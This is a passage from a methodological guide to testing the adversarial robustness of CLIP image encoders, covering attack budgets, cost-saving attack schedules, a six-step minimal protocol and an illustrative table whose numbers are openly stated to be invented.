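Images that an attack has already broken can also be skipped across budgets, so only those that withstand the attacks at 2/255 are attacked at 4/255. For 1,000 images, an encoder with the average accuracies of FARE², and two attacks of 100 gradients each, running both attacks on every image at both budgets takes 400,000 gradients. Skipping the images that the encoder gets wrong before any attack, and then those already broken, reduces this to between 174,000 and 220,000.

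For a finer curve of accuracy against budget, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each image. With seven budgets, the tester starts with the middle one, then tries a smaller budget if the attack succeeds or a larger one if it fails. This takes three attacks per image instead of seven to find the smallest budget, if any, at which the attack succeeds.

Short attacks can also be enough for a first evaluation of adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues used a targeted attack with three target classes and 20 steps for each, and the results differed from those of the full AutoAttack by less than 0.5 points on average. The gap could be larger for CLIP encoders evaluated on hundreds of classes, so a few encoders should be tested with both attacks.

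### A minimal protocol

A team with little computing time may object that it can afford only one budget. It would do better to cut the number of images. Using 500 images per dataset instead of 1,000 raises the standard error of a 13-dataset average from about 0.4 to 0.6 points. Leaving out 4/255 would hide an 11.4-point gap between FARE² and TeCoA⁴. A small but sound comparison needs the following:

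1. List at least 500 images per dataset, and measure clean accuracy on them for every encoder, including the original CLIP.
2. Attack at each training budget in the comparison and at twice the largest one, starting with the smallest and passing on only the survivors.
3. At each budget, run adaptive PGD on cross-entropy and then on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps each.
4. At the largest training budget, give 200 survivors of each encoder 200 steps and then Square Attack. If more than a few break, strengthen the attack for every encoder and repeat the test.
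5. Attack 100 images at 128/255 and confirm that accuracy falls to about zero.
6. For a test-time defence, include the defence in every attack.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the results might look for two encoders and a defence. Accuracies are in percent, averaged over 13 datasets with 1,000 images each, and the last row gives the difference with its paired standard error.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 128/255 | Survivors broken by the extra attacks |
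|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 73.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | no survivors |
| A | 2/255 | 67.1 | 43.4 | 20.3 | 2.1 | 0 | 2 of 200 |
| B | 4/255 | 54.6 | 43.0 | 31.6 | 12.4 | 0 | 1 of 200 |
| A with a test-time defence, adaptive attack | 2/255 | 64.8 | 44.1 | 21.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 3 of 200 |
| A minus B | | +12.5 ± 0.4 | +0.4 ± 0.4 | −11.3 ± 0.4 | −10.3 ± 0.3 | | |

The caption should give the settings that all rows share: the image list, the image size at which the budget applies, the class texts, the precision, and the loss, step size and number of starts for each attack. A reader who expects few attacks can then choose A, and one who expects attacks at 4/255 can choose B, but the table gives no reason to prefer either at 2/255.
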